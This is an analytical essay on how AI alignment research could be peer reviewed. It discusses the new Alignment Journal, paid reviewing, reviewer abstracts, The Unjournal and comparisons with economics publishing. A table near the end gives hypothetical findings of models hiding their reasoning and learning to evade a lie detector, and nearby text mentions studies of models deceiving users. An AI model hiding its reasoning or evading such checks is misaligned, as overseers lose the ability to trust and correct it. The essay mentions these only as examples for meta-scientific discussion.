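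That is a good case for posting first but a less convincing one for stopping there, because comments depend on who happens to be interested, and people outside the field are the least likely to comment. *An Alignment Journal*, by the founders of a planned journal for alignment research, says that forums and preprint servers are fast but generally lack certification and institutional legitimacy. Trends and hype can also leave some work without reviewers.

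### What employers and funders credit

An alignment researcher deciding whether to spend a month turning a forum post into a paper has much less evidence to use than an economist, who can look up how publishing in the top five journals relates to tenure.

The MATS fellowship requires applicants to Demski's group to be able to read and write mathematical proofs and to have some fluency with probability and expected utility theory. An applicant could demonstrate these skills in a forum post, a thesis or a published paper. A careful proof in a public post may serve the same purpose as a job market paper in economics, since the mentor can read it himself. But these are one mentor's requirements for theoretical work, and a group that trains models would presumably want evidence of programming skill instead.

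Demski wrote a report to his supporters after Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, prompted him to. It lists the two ILIAD papers, recordings of his research meetings, a month of daily posts and the people he had mentored. He had already obtained grants and donations for 2025 and 2026, so his supporters were evidently willing to back someone whose output included a lot of informal writing. The report doesn't show whether they gave because of the papers, the posts or his earlier reputation, and a newcomer with the same number of posts might not have raised the money.

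Membership of the Alignment Forum probably works as a credential too, because several members have to admire a candidate's work first. But membership, like karma, is only informative to employers who know the forum. A conference acceptance is easier for outsiders to interpret, which matters most to researchers who may want a university post later or who have no contacts in alignment.

This evidence comes from one research group and one established researcher, and it doesn't show what the AI companies and the largest funders reward. Employers who can judge alignment research directly have good reason to read an applicant's posts. It would take hiring records or a survey of the people who make hiring decisions to learn whether these employers give much extra credit for a published version.

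## What formal venues is the alignment field building?

Alignment researchers are starting a peer-reviewed journal, the Alignment Journal, for theoretical work that machine learning conferences handle badly. By early September 2026 it had begun inviting selected authors to submit papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its founders had already tried two of its more unusual ideas, paid reviewing and public reviewer abstracts, at a small conference.

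### Two trial runs

ILIAD is a yearly conference. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley, California, in August and September 2024, and the organisers decided to publish proceedings. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, reported that the nine papers took more than eight months to come out, and thought publication should take no more than two.

The organisers lacked experience with reviewing and had other priorities. They also assigned each submitting author two randomly chosen papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. A small, specialised venue can therefore still match papers with the wrong reviewers, as large machine learning conferences do with unusual papers.

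The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place in August 2025. This time the organisers offered to pay reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a reviewer abstract, a short public account of the paper's strengths, limits and likely readers. *Announcing ILIAD2* also promised an invitation to give a featured talk to anyone whose paper was provisionally accepted. Authors could still publish the same work elsewhere, before or after.

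A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, with another $100 for the reviewer abstract. In April 2026 the Alignment Journal put the cost at about $850 a paper, based on 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract. If every review earned at least $200, about half were rated excellent. The organisers hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the arrangement.

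Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suspected that they should tie payment to the whole discussion, not just the first report. But the conference date probably sped up the first reports anyway, and the trial had no unpaid reviewers for comparison, so it can't show what effect payment had.

The reviewer abstracts went better. The organisers had expected reviewers and authors to fight over the wording, but very few did. One reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned in his abstract for Demski's second ILIAD paper on UDT that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He also noted that the paper assumes an agent's copies can recognise each other and coordinate. He still recommended it to people interested in UDT or in how to compare decision theories.

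In another, Rif Saurous reviewed a mathematical model of why larger AI systems acquire general abilities. He noted that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why general abilities appear so suddenly above a certain size. Readers of these papers learn what worried the people who accepted them, which an economist can't learn from seeing an article in a top-five journal.

The journal chose these examples itself, so they may be better than average. But its instructions probably helped. The journal asked reviewers to write 150 to 500 words and to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of just calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

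### What the journal wants to publish

The founders think that journals, conferences, workshops and forums all serve some alignment research poorly. Traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour short-term performance gains over understanding. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication for their CVs.

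Alignment papers already have some formal outlets. AAAI (2025), the proceedings of a large general AI conference, includes a 586-page issue for the conference's alignment track. The founders' case is stronger for theory, especially theory that needs reviewers from mathematics, economics or philosophy as well as computer science.

The editors of the Alignment Journal therefore want claims whose importance doesn't depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. These could be theorems, impossibility results or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors also want negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain.

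They judge papers on three criteria:

- **Correctness.** The proofs, methods and arguments must be sound, and serious caveats must be prominent, for example in the abstract. Empirical results that are hard to reproduce count for less.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve our understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score isn't enough, but a good synthesis of known results can be.
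- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing to read now.

The third criterion is unusually demanding. Almost any correct paper could be useful to somebody eventually, but that isn't enough to meet it, and the editors direct such papers to arXiv or a journal that checks only correctness.

The desk-rejection list rules out much of what alignment researchers currently produce. Editors will normally decline these without review:

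- interpretability results that report what was found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmark and dataset papers
- training techniques that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance
- methods of attacking or defending models that don't engage with theory
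- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

For now the journal is also unlikely to review papers on AI governance, human-AI interaction, cognitive science or the practical side of security.

The two forum ideas in the previous section would probably fare very differently. Huben and colleagues' sparse autoencoder paper, which ICLR accepted, might be rejected without review, because it mostly reports the results of applying a method to particular models. The later finding that models with random weights get similar scores would have a better chance, since it concerns what we can infer from those scores. The UDT proofs are close to an ideal submission. So for evaluations, benchmarks and most interpretability work, the second tier will still be a machine learning conference.

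Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe AI. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, an OpenAI researcher who won a 2026 Fields Medal in mathematics. Until the journal has published some papers, outsiders will have to judge it largely by who its editors and advisers are.

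Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors, run operations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also contributed some money, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, provides in-kind support.

### From preprint to version of record

An author must first post the paper under her own name on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC (for computational complexity), PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. A forum post alone doesn't qualify. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository won't take. Without an exception, a position paper meant for arXiv could be neither posted nor accepted, because arXiv requires acceptance first and the journal requires posting first.

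Reviewers can also see from the required preprint who wrote the paper. The founders consider hiding authors' names hopeless now that preprints are public and language models can guess the author.

A senior editor then screens the paper and usually recruits an action editor to lead the review. The journal's website lists papers that pass the screening, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. Editors check the volunteers' expertise and also look for reviewers themselves. Authors may suggest reviewers, but editors typically invite only one of those suggested.

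Volunteering brings in people who want to read the paper, which is a forum's great advantage, but it may also attract the author's friends and rivals. The founders argue that this bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers. *SciPost Physics*, a fairly new physics journal, already invites any researcher to report on papers under review.

If a paper appears on the public list and is never published, readers can work out that the journal rejected it or the author withdrew it. The founders say feedback on this has been more positive than negative, but researchers from fields where rejections stay private, such as economics, may still prefer to submit elsewhere.

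Under the April 2026 plans, the reviewers, authors and editor then discuss the paper in private, in something like a small moderated forum. The authors don't know who the reviewers are. Reviewers can ask questions before writing a full report, so a misunderstanding needn't lead to long criticism. Privacy should make people more candid, particularly junior reviewers who might fear reprisals, but outsiders can't read the discussion.

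If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer writes the reviewer abstract, drawing on the whole discussion, and the others may sign it. Authors needn't agree with the abstract and can ask for changes. If they find the final wording unacceptable, their only option is to withdraw the paper, so most will presumably tolerate an unflattering sentence.

The journal then publishes the version of record, which is free to read, and doesn't charge the author. The preprint can stay online, but no other journal or conference may publish the same work. Authors can submit an expanded version of a conference paper if it goes much further than the original. Adding the proofs that the conference version left out isn't enough.

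This last rule addresses a concern raised in the comments on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal on the Alignment Forum. One reader said that people got their work into a real conference, then sent it to an existing journal on artificial general intelligence so that it was published somewhere. A new journal that republished conference papers unchanged could easily be used the same way.

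### What a review would pay

The Alignment Journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000, much more than ODYSSEY offered. The table breaks down two examples from the journal's April 2026 post, both for a 20-page paper.

| Part of the payment | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 plus $20 a page | $500 | $500 |
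| Base doubled for an excellent review | $0 | $500 |
| $100 for each week before the four-week deadline | $100 | $200 |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

A paper with one review of the second kind and two of the first would cost $2,700, close to the $3,000 average that the founders consider reasonable. They estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so $3,000 would add 1.5 to 6 percent.

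The pay scale rewards care more than speed, at least for long papers. On a 20-page paper, an excellent rating adds $500, while a reviewer who replied the same day could earn only $400 for speed. On a five-page paper, the rating adds $200, the same as finishing two weeks early. The speed bonus may not make reviews much faster, judging by the small effect of paying economics referees to be punctual.

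Paying reviewers by the page gives editors with a limited budget a reason to prefer short papers. The founders don't mind, because editors who get reviews for free can waste a lot of expert time on long papers that contain little.

The founders are more worried about disputes. An editor decides whether a review is excellent, so a reviewer who gets the lower rate may suspect that the editor wanted a kinder report or was favouring a friend. Academics who don't know the journal may think it is a way for researchers to pay each other with donors' money. And some of the best reviewers can't take the money, including most staff at the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign students on some visas. The journal would let them direct it to a charity, but the founders admit this is a much weaker incentive. They say they will change or drop the payments if they do more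 harm than good.

### Can it publish in a month?

Riedel said the journal's "ambitious goal" was to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. The reviewers' nominal deadline is four weeks, so a reviewer who took all of it would use up the whole month. Even if every report arrived in two weeks, the editor would have only two more to screen the paper, recruit reviewers, settle the discussion, get a revision and agree on a reviewer abstract. Even *AER: Insights* took four months on average just to accept a paper.

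Authors may also be slow to revise, as they are in economics, and the Alignment Journal has less control over them than over its reviewers. It plans to hurry authors by setting periodic deadlines for awards, which will only motivate those who think they might win one.

The launch has also been slower than the founders hoped. Riedel had named April 2026 as the earliest date for first submissions, but the journal was only beginning to invite papers by early September. It had not yet published any articles or turnaround times, so no one could judge whether it would meet its one-month goal.

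Software may save some of the time spent finding reviewers. In its post on adapting to AI, the Alignment Journal cites a survey in which 75 percent of editors named finding willing reviewers as the hardest part of their job. The journal is building a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers, including people in neighbouring fields whom the editors wouldn't know. This is a sensible use of AI because an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds.

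The journal may also buy AI-written reports on submissions, at about $30 each, and show them to reviewers who have already filed their own. In a trial at AAAI's 2026 conference, each of 22,977 papers received a clearly labelled AI review, without a score, for less than $1 a paper. Across 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially finding technical errors. But 49.4 percent of reviewers said the AI missed things a person would catch, and it was weak at judging novelty and significance. AI could therefore help with the journal's first criterion, correctness, but people would still have to decide whether a paper offers insight and is worth reading now.

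Reviewers might also get private AI comments on their draft reviews. ICLR tried this on more than 20,000 reviews in 2025, using AI to flag vague criticisms and points the paper had already addressed. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 percent revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 percent of the time. The Alignment Journal expects few enough papers that an editor could check the AI's comments before a reviewer saw them.

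### Objections on the forum

When the founders announced the Alignment Journal, forum readers worried, among other things, about low-quality submissions. One suggested making authors stake money that they would lose if reviewers judged the paper to be slop. Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a ten-year-old physics journal that charges a publication fee of about $700 but waives it for almost anyone who asks. As far as he knows, bad papers haven't overrun it, and rejection by editors seems to be enough. He expects the same to work for the Alignment Journal at first, but isn't sure how soon its editors will need automated help.

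The physics example is encouraging but limited, because *Quantum* grew mostly before language models could write a plausible paper, and a journal on alignment will attract authors who use them heavily. The Alignment Journal allows authors and reviewers to use AI as much as they like, so its editors will have to recognise weak arguments even when they are well written. Asking authors for a stake would also fit badly with the plan to charge them nothing.

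Another reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making their capability tests more prestigious. Riedel replied that the risk of bias, or the appearance of it, would outweigh the benefits of company funding. He was more open to personal donations from current or former employees.

Turning down the companies' money doesn't remove their influence, because Van Roy and Tsimerman both work for such companies. It would be hard to assemble a strong board in this field without people like them. An adviser can agree to act as ombudsman and hear authors' complaints against editors. In April the founders still listed the conflict-of-interest policy as undecided, though they need one before an editor handles a paper from her own employer.

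In a third exchange, one reader thought that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take very speculative work. Riedel worried that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal, and said the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. He also wrote that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters. The scope the editors later announced is a compromise. It includes moral philosophy and decision theory but requires arguments precise enough to be wrong, so an exploratory essay whose concepts are still unsettled will probably stay on the forum.

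Someone else suggested that the journal reduce publication bias by accepting experiments on the strength of their design, before anyone knows the results. Riedel gave this low priority. He expected theoretical work to suffer less from publication bias than economics does, and thought compulsory registration would fail unless other journals required it too, because authors could submit to those that didn't. He is probably right about proofs, but the journal also invites rigorous studies of misalignment in the leading AI systems. A researcher who tries fifty prompts and reports only the alarming results introduces much the same bias as an economist who runs fifty regressions and reports only the significant ones.

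When the founders first announced the journal, they warned that, if badly run, it could become a bottleneck where researchers chase status, but they also want editing and reviewing for it to help people's careers. They plan to set a fairly modest bar for acceptance and mark the best papers with a few awards. They acknowledge that editors would choose award winners less openly than reviewers choose papers, and that authors would find those decisions harder to appeal. If employers start counting the awards, alignment could develop a small version of economists' fixation on the top five journals. The reviewer abstracts would give employers who read them a better basis for judgment.

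### Reviewing papers without publishing them

The Unjournal reviews papers without publishing them, so authors can still send them to a journal. It pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, mainly in economics and other social sciences, and posts their evaluations and ratings with the authors' replies. It wants these ratings to replace the yes-or-no decision that journals make. Its founder, David Reinstein, also co-wrote *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out the plans for the Alignment Journal.

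The Unjournal makes no decision to accept or reject, so readers can see critical evaluations alongside favourable ones. The Alignment Journal will write reviewer abstracts only for papers it accepts, so readers of a rejected preprint won't find out what the reviewers disliked about it. Authors get less from The Unjournal's approach, because a committee looking for a journal publication on a CV may not know how to weigh a set of ratings.

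The Unjournal may start reviewing more alignment research. In April, its *Team Discussion* (2026) asked members whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. It also asked whether to evaluate *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a post by the philosopher Toby Ord about how efficiently AI companies can improve models through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Ord drew a chain of numerical conclusions from charts with some values removed, and an expert could usefully check each step. Reviewing the post directly would give readers an independent assessment without making Ord spend weeks turning it into a paper.

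*Distill*, an online machine learning journal that began in 2017, was well liked, but its editors stopped accepting papers in 2021. It published carefully designed web articles, many of them interactive and several on interpretability. The editors said that the volunteers were burnt out, that coaching authors conflicted with judging their work, and that most people writing such articles could by then publish them on their own websites.

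The Alignment Journal's founders have taken some of this into account. They won't support interactive articles, which they think take too much effort for the benefit, and they may begin with plain PDFs. *Proceedings of ILIAD* accepted that editors would have to do some mentoring while there were only about 25 submissions, but planned to separate editing from mentoring if the number grew. The journal has a software lead and a head of operations, so it relies less on volunteers for routine work. But the founders don't intend to pay the editors, who will have to screen papers, find reviewers and settle disputes.

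## Which parts of the economics model would carry over?

Economists can live with slow journals because of conditions that the journals don't create. A working paper is complete when it appears, and economists broadly agree on what a convincing paper contains. Colleagues question the draft at seminars. Universities reward publication and pay authors while they wait for it, and the finding usually still matters when the journal prints it. Alignment researchers have some of these conditions and could easily create others. But when their research measures a particular AI model, they can't control whether the finding will still matter by the time a journal prints it.

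### A complete first version

An alignment preprint on arXiv is normally as complete as an economist's working paper, but a forum post may be less complete, as the Sparse Coding interim report was.

Some alignment papers are complete but lack a suitable second tier, because they have no obvious journal or conference to go to. Adam Shimi proposed an alignment journal in 2021, in *The case for a journal of AI alignment*. He named two long, finished manuscripts as hard to place in traditional venues: *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about trained systems that develop goals of their own, and *Logical Induction*, about assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

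Incomplete posts are less of a problem than they seem. People can keep writing them as long as authors clearly label complete manuscripts and number and date each version.

### Standards of evidence

A labour economist can guess most of the checks a referee will ask for, because the referee does similar work. Alignment researchers share much less. When commenters suggested writing a textbook instead of founding a journal, Shimi replied that the field's branches don't have the same fundamentals. The opening chapters on embedded agency (how an agent reasons about a world that contains it) would have little in common with those on preference learning (how a machine infers what people want). One commenter answered that psychology textbooks routinely present several incompatible theories, with good evidence for each.

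Economic theorists and empirical economists publish in the same journals although they judge papers differently. Alignment researchers already have workable standards for proofs, and they can borrow many of machine learning's standards for experiments. They have the most trouble judging conceptual arguments, where two experts may disagree about whether the question makes sense.

Riedel, one of the Alignment Journal's managing editors, has considered separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers, each with its own standards. He thought this would be hard to do well while the journal was new. For any type of work, he would also ask whether reviewers could meaningfully improve it, and whether other researchers could learn anything credible from the fact that it was published. A speculative essay could fail both tests and still be worth reading on a forum.

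### Scrutiny of drafts

Alignment researchers criticise each other's drafts, but often in private. Shimi wrote that the only expert peer review he saw for this kind of work took place in private Google Docs. Authors with the right contacts get good comments that way, but readers can only see whom the author thanks and guess how carefully those people read the draft.

Comments on the Alignment Forum are public but may be shallower. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a discussion about creating a proper review process for the forum, one participant expected reviewers to engage poorly with details, because commenters seldom engage well with them now and often don't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. Another argued that reviewers would have to be better judges than the authors, which they thought unlikely. A third wasn't confident that in-depth reviews were worth senior researchers'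 time, since some of them had already argued at length about the deep disagreements behind the most popular posts.

These are a few people's impressions, and commenters sometimes catch mistakes, as one did with Demski's puzzle about the two boxes. But the worry about senior researchers' time is serious, because every formal design needs more of their time.

A commenter on Shimi's proposal suggested a way to use less reviewer time. Reviewers put off reviews because the job has no natural end, so an editor could book them for two hours instead of setting a due date. They would join a call, read the paper, clear up each other's confusions and try to finish the review before hanging up. Four reviewers would spend one working day in total. The format is close to an economics seminar, and it would suit a conceptual post much better than a 60-page proof.

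In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review posts publicly to learn what peer review in alignment might look like. Such reviews help later readers, but some authors may find them more painful than a hard seminar, where few people outside the room hear the criticism.

### Rewards and salaries

Economists put up with two years of revisions because tenure committees count the publication. In 2021, none of the big alignment organisations were explicitly pushing their staff to publish, according to Shimi, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its research private by default. He used this to reassure people who feared that a journal would bring in academia's "publish or perish" culture, which he thought wouldn't happen as long as jobs and funding didn't depend on publication.

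If nobody rewards publication, few authors will spend a month on a formal version that their colleagues don't need. Employers therefore have to give some credit for journal papers, but the more credit they give, the more reason authors have to write for the referees. Employers could reduce this problem by treating a published paper as one piece of evidence among several, as economics departments do when they hire new PhDs.

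A new journal may not count for much in hiring for university posts in computer science. In Shimi's experience, recruiters there look almost entirely at conference papers. He suggested letting authors submit extended versions of their conference papers so that they could have both a conference and a journal publication, and the Alignment Journal allows this if the new version adds enough.

The wait is also harder on researchers outside universities. An assistant professor has a salary for about six years. Suppose an independent researcher has a one-year grant, submits a paper in month six and applies for more money in month nine. A two-year review would give her a decision 21 months after she applies, and a four-month review would still be one month late. A one-month review would give her a decision in time. An AI company employee doesn't have this problem, but the company may have moved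 her to another project before the referees reply.

### How quickly alignment findings date

The invented economist's estimate of how free bus passes affect school attendance would probably be as useful in 2019 as in 2015, because schools and buses change slowly, but AI models change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score and has measured how long each leading model had the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

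The table shows how many leads of seven weeks would fit into reviews of different lengths.

| Time in review | Seven-week leads |
|---|---|
| One month, the Alignment Journal's goal | 0.6 |
| Four months, the average at *AER: Insights* | 2.5 |
| Two years, typical of leading economics journals | 15 |
| 50 months, the slowest tenth of economics articles in 2020 | 31 |

These numbers somewhat exaggerate how much changes. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also points out that recent leaders have improved on their predecessors by smaller steps.

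The total improvement is a better guide. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 28 points over a two-year review. The top model in December 2024, o1, scored about 143. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, that scored about 147. The margins of error overlap, but a study of the best model of 2024 could easily have been published after a small model had caught up with it.

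A new model's higher capability score doesn't show whether it deceives users more or less than the old one. The old finding might still hold, but someone has to repeat the test to find out. The test therefore often stays useful longer than its original result, provided the authors share their prompts and code. *The Alignment Journal* says reviewer abstracts should warn readers when authors haven't shared what others need to reproduce the work.

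A theorem ages differently because it doesn't describe any particular model. One paper from the ODYSSEY conference, which *An Alignment Journal* summarizes, concerns very wide neural networks with random weights. It proves that their outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the simple curve each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell-curve distribution. New models can't make this result false, but it could become less interesting if developers stopped using networks like these.

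Conceptual arguments fall somewhere in between. They depend on premises about what AI systems are like, which can stop being true, but a reader can check those premises against a new system without repeating an experiment. The Alignment Journal aims to publish claims that outlast any particular model.

| Claim | What remains once the model is obsolete |
|---|---|
| Model X hid its reasoning in 20 percent of tests | A historical figure, plus the test if the authors shared it |
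| Three models trained against a lie detector learned to evade it | A hypothesis to test on the next model |
| An agent that meets conditions A and B never gains by rewriting itself | The whole claim |

A proof can wait two years for a careful referee and lose little of its value, although other researchers may waste time building on it if it turns out to be wrong. A measurement of an AI model is most useful in the first few weeks, when people are still deciding how to use the model. A quick check by one competent person in that period is more useful than three excellent reports the following year.

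### The dispute over a formal tier

The best argument for formal review is that experts already do a lot of reviewing that most people don't benefit from. Comments in a private document help one author. A newcomer without contacts gets no comments, and an official who reads the finished post can't tell whether anybody checked it. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the Alignment Journal's founders, argues that experts get little credit for informal reviews, so only the most popular work reliably receives a deep one. The founders want funders and researchers in neighbouring fields to be able to recognise the best results without knowing the people involved.

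Funders act on research that no journal has certified. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has directed more than $145 million in grants to improving water quality. *The Unjournal*, a forum post about the organisation of the same name, reports that a 2022 analysis by Kremer and colleagues strongly influenced that decision, although no peer-reviewed journal had published it. GiveWell had to rely on the authors' reputations and its own judgement. A $3,000 review would have cost about 0.002% of the grants.

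Several commenters on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* argued that a new journal can't certify much. Outsiders have heard of NeurIPS, so acceptance there means something to them, but publishing in an unknown journal may even make the work look worse. One commenter recalled people on Twitter criticising the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl helped to found, even though causal inference was a more advanced field than alignment.

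The same commenter's stronger objection was that a separate journal would cut alignment researchers off from the people who build AI systems. Conferences had begun adding keywords for AI safety, and authors who got papers accepted under them would review the next year's submissions, so mainstream machine learning was slowly gaining reviewers who understood the subject. Alignment researchers would interrupt this process if they moved their papers to a separate journal. The Alignment Journal partly avoids the problem because it turns away most of the experimental work that suits conferences, but the theorists who publish there will still be less visible to other machine learning researchers.

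Another critic argued that alignment researchers often choose a topic because academics neglect it, so they and their funders will have moved on by the time a journal makes it respectable. This seems overstated. Researchers have worked on updateless decision theory for more than fifteen years, and alignment researchers kept studying interpretability after it became popular.

Critics also said that journal articles are often a year or more out of date when they appear. Shimi answered that this does little harm in a field where everyone has already read the preprint, and economists' experience supports him, at least for theory. One critic proposed a compromise, an overlay journal, which reviews papers that stay on arXiv instead of hosting its own copies, as *Quantum* does. The Alignment Journal is similar in that it requires a preprint, but it publishes its own version of record.

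The commenter who worried about prestige wasn't against a journal forever. He or she expected the balance to change within about three years and listed four signs that the time had come, most of which should be true:

- Alignment researchers publish three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers in causal inference did in 2021.
- About three strongly committed tenured professors at top-ten universities want to be editors, along with about three other sympathetic professors who have around 10,000 citations each.
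- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into the top AI venues. The commenter's estimate for 2021 was about two.
- There is more than a 20 percent chance that somebody else will start a worse journal within three years.

The second condition seems at least close to being met, since the Alignment Journal's board includes professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The number of great papers without a suitable venue matters more, and the journal's first submissions will be the best evidence of it so far. If there are only 20 a year, paying reviewers would cost about $60,000.

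### Four designs

The following comparison assumes a much larger field, with 200 papers a year. It also assumes that a thorough set of reviews costs $3,000, the average that the Alignment Journal's founders consider reasonable. The delays for the working paper series and for public evaluation are guesses, since nobody has run either at this scale in alignment.

| Design | Delay | Reviewer cost a year | Who gains most | Likeliest failure |
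|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy economics whole | Two years, or more after rejections | $1.2 million of mostly unpaid time, if two journals review each paper | Theorists with permanent posts | Findings date before publication |
| Lightly screened working paper series | About a week | $40,000, at $200 a paper | Authors of conceptual work that arXiv won't take | Authors don't bother to rewrite their posts |
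| Fast journal built on preprints | One month at best, probably four or more at first | $600,000 | Theorists, and newcomers without contacts | Too few qualified reviewers |
| Public evaluation without a journal | About two months | $600,000, or $150,000 for the 50 most influential papers | Funders and officials | Employers ignore the ratings |

*Global priorities*, part of The Unjournal's documentation, puts the time from first presentation to publication in economics at two to six years. If alignment research copied the whole economics system, a theorist with a permanent job might accept that delay in return for demanding referees. Researchers on one-year grants couldn't wait that long, and findings about a current model would be out of date by the time they were published.

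Alignment researchers also couldn't copy economics' ranking of journals, because they don't have hundreds of journals to rank. An economist turned down by a top-five journal tries a field journal, and readers learn something about the paper from where it is published. With one specialist journal, a rejected alignment researcher would have to go back to the conferences or leave the work as a preprint.

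A lightly screened working paper series would carry over. An editor would spend an hour or two checking that a manuscript is complete, states its claims and evidence, and cites earlier posts on the subject. The series would then give it a number and keep every version. If Google Scholar indexed the series, people who write evidence summaries for governments would be more likely to find the work. Researchers could also post formal versions of position papers there before a journal or conference accepts them, which arXiv no longer allows.

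Screening the papers would cost little, but writing them would take a lot of time. At 100 hours each, about what David Manheim's Goodhart post needed, 200 papers would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people's working years. A funder could pay for editing instead. At $2,000 a paper, the amount Manheim's third project spent, that would cost $400,000 a year, ten times as much as the screening. Without such help, many authors would probably decide that a number on a working paper isn't worth the effort. If the series became popular, outsiders might mistake the screening for peer review, as some readers presumably do with NBER papers.

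The founders of the Alignment Journal chose to build a fast journal on preprints. They preferred a journal to a conference because authors can submit to a journal at any time and because conferences draw many of their reviewers from the people submitting papers. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

An alignment journal that reviewed 200 papers a year, with three reviews per paper, would need 600 reviews, each paid about $1,000. If a careful review takes 20 hours, reviewers would earn $50 an hour and together work 12,000 hours a year, equivalent to six full-time jobs. *An Alignment Journal* suggests that researchers should spend between none and a quarter of their working time on reviewing, but few will want to spend a quarter. If each reviewer agreed to four reviews a year, the journal would need 150 reviewers, more than the 50 to 100 members the Alignment Forum had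 in 2021.

The budget also has to cover reviews of rejected papers. If the journal accepts half of the papers it sends out for review, each published article costs $6,000 in reviews, a little above the $1,000 to $5,000 that journals with open-access fees typically charge authors. A funder who cares about alignment might well pay that. But the money won't create more experts, and if only four people understand a subject and all of them are busy, reviews will be as slow as at an ordinary journal.

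Alignment research could adopt public evaluation without a journal, which The Unjournal already does in economics. According to Sciety, a site that gathers evaluations of preprints, people other than the authors can request a review, and reviewers can typically choose whether to sign. Researchers don't have to submit their work, so the organisers can pick work that people already rely on, including company reports and forum posts that no journal would consider. For example, The Unjournal commissioned an economist and a biologist to evaluate a forecast about cultured meat by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Both raised specific doubts and suggested that the forecast may have been too pessimistic.

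Choosing the papers also saves money, because the organisers can skip those that hardly anyone uses. *Global priorities* adds that a journal's name is a noisy signal, since where a paper is published depends partly on connections and a clever choice of where to submit. A funder learns more from detailed ratings. But an author who expects no credit from employers has little reason to answer a critic or revise the paper. Evaluations would then still help the people who read them, but the papers would not change.
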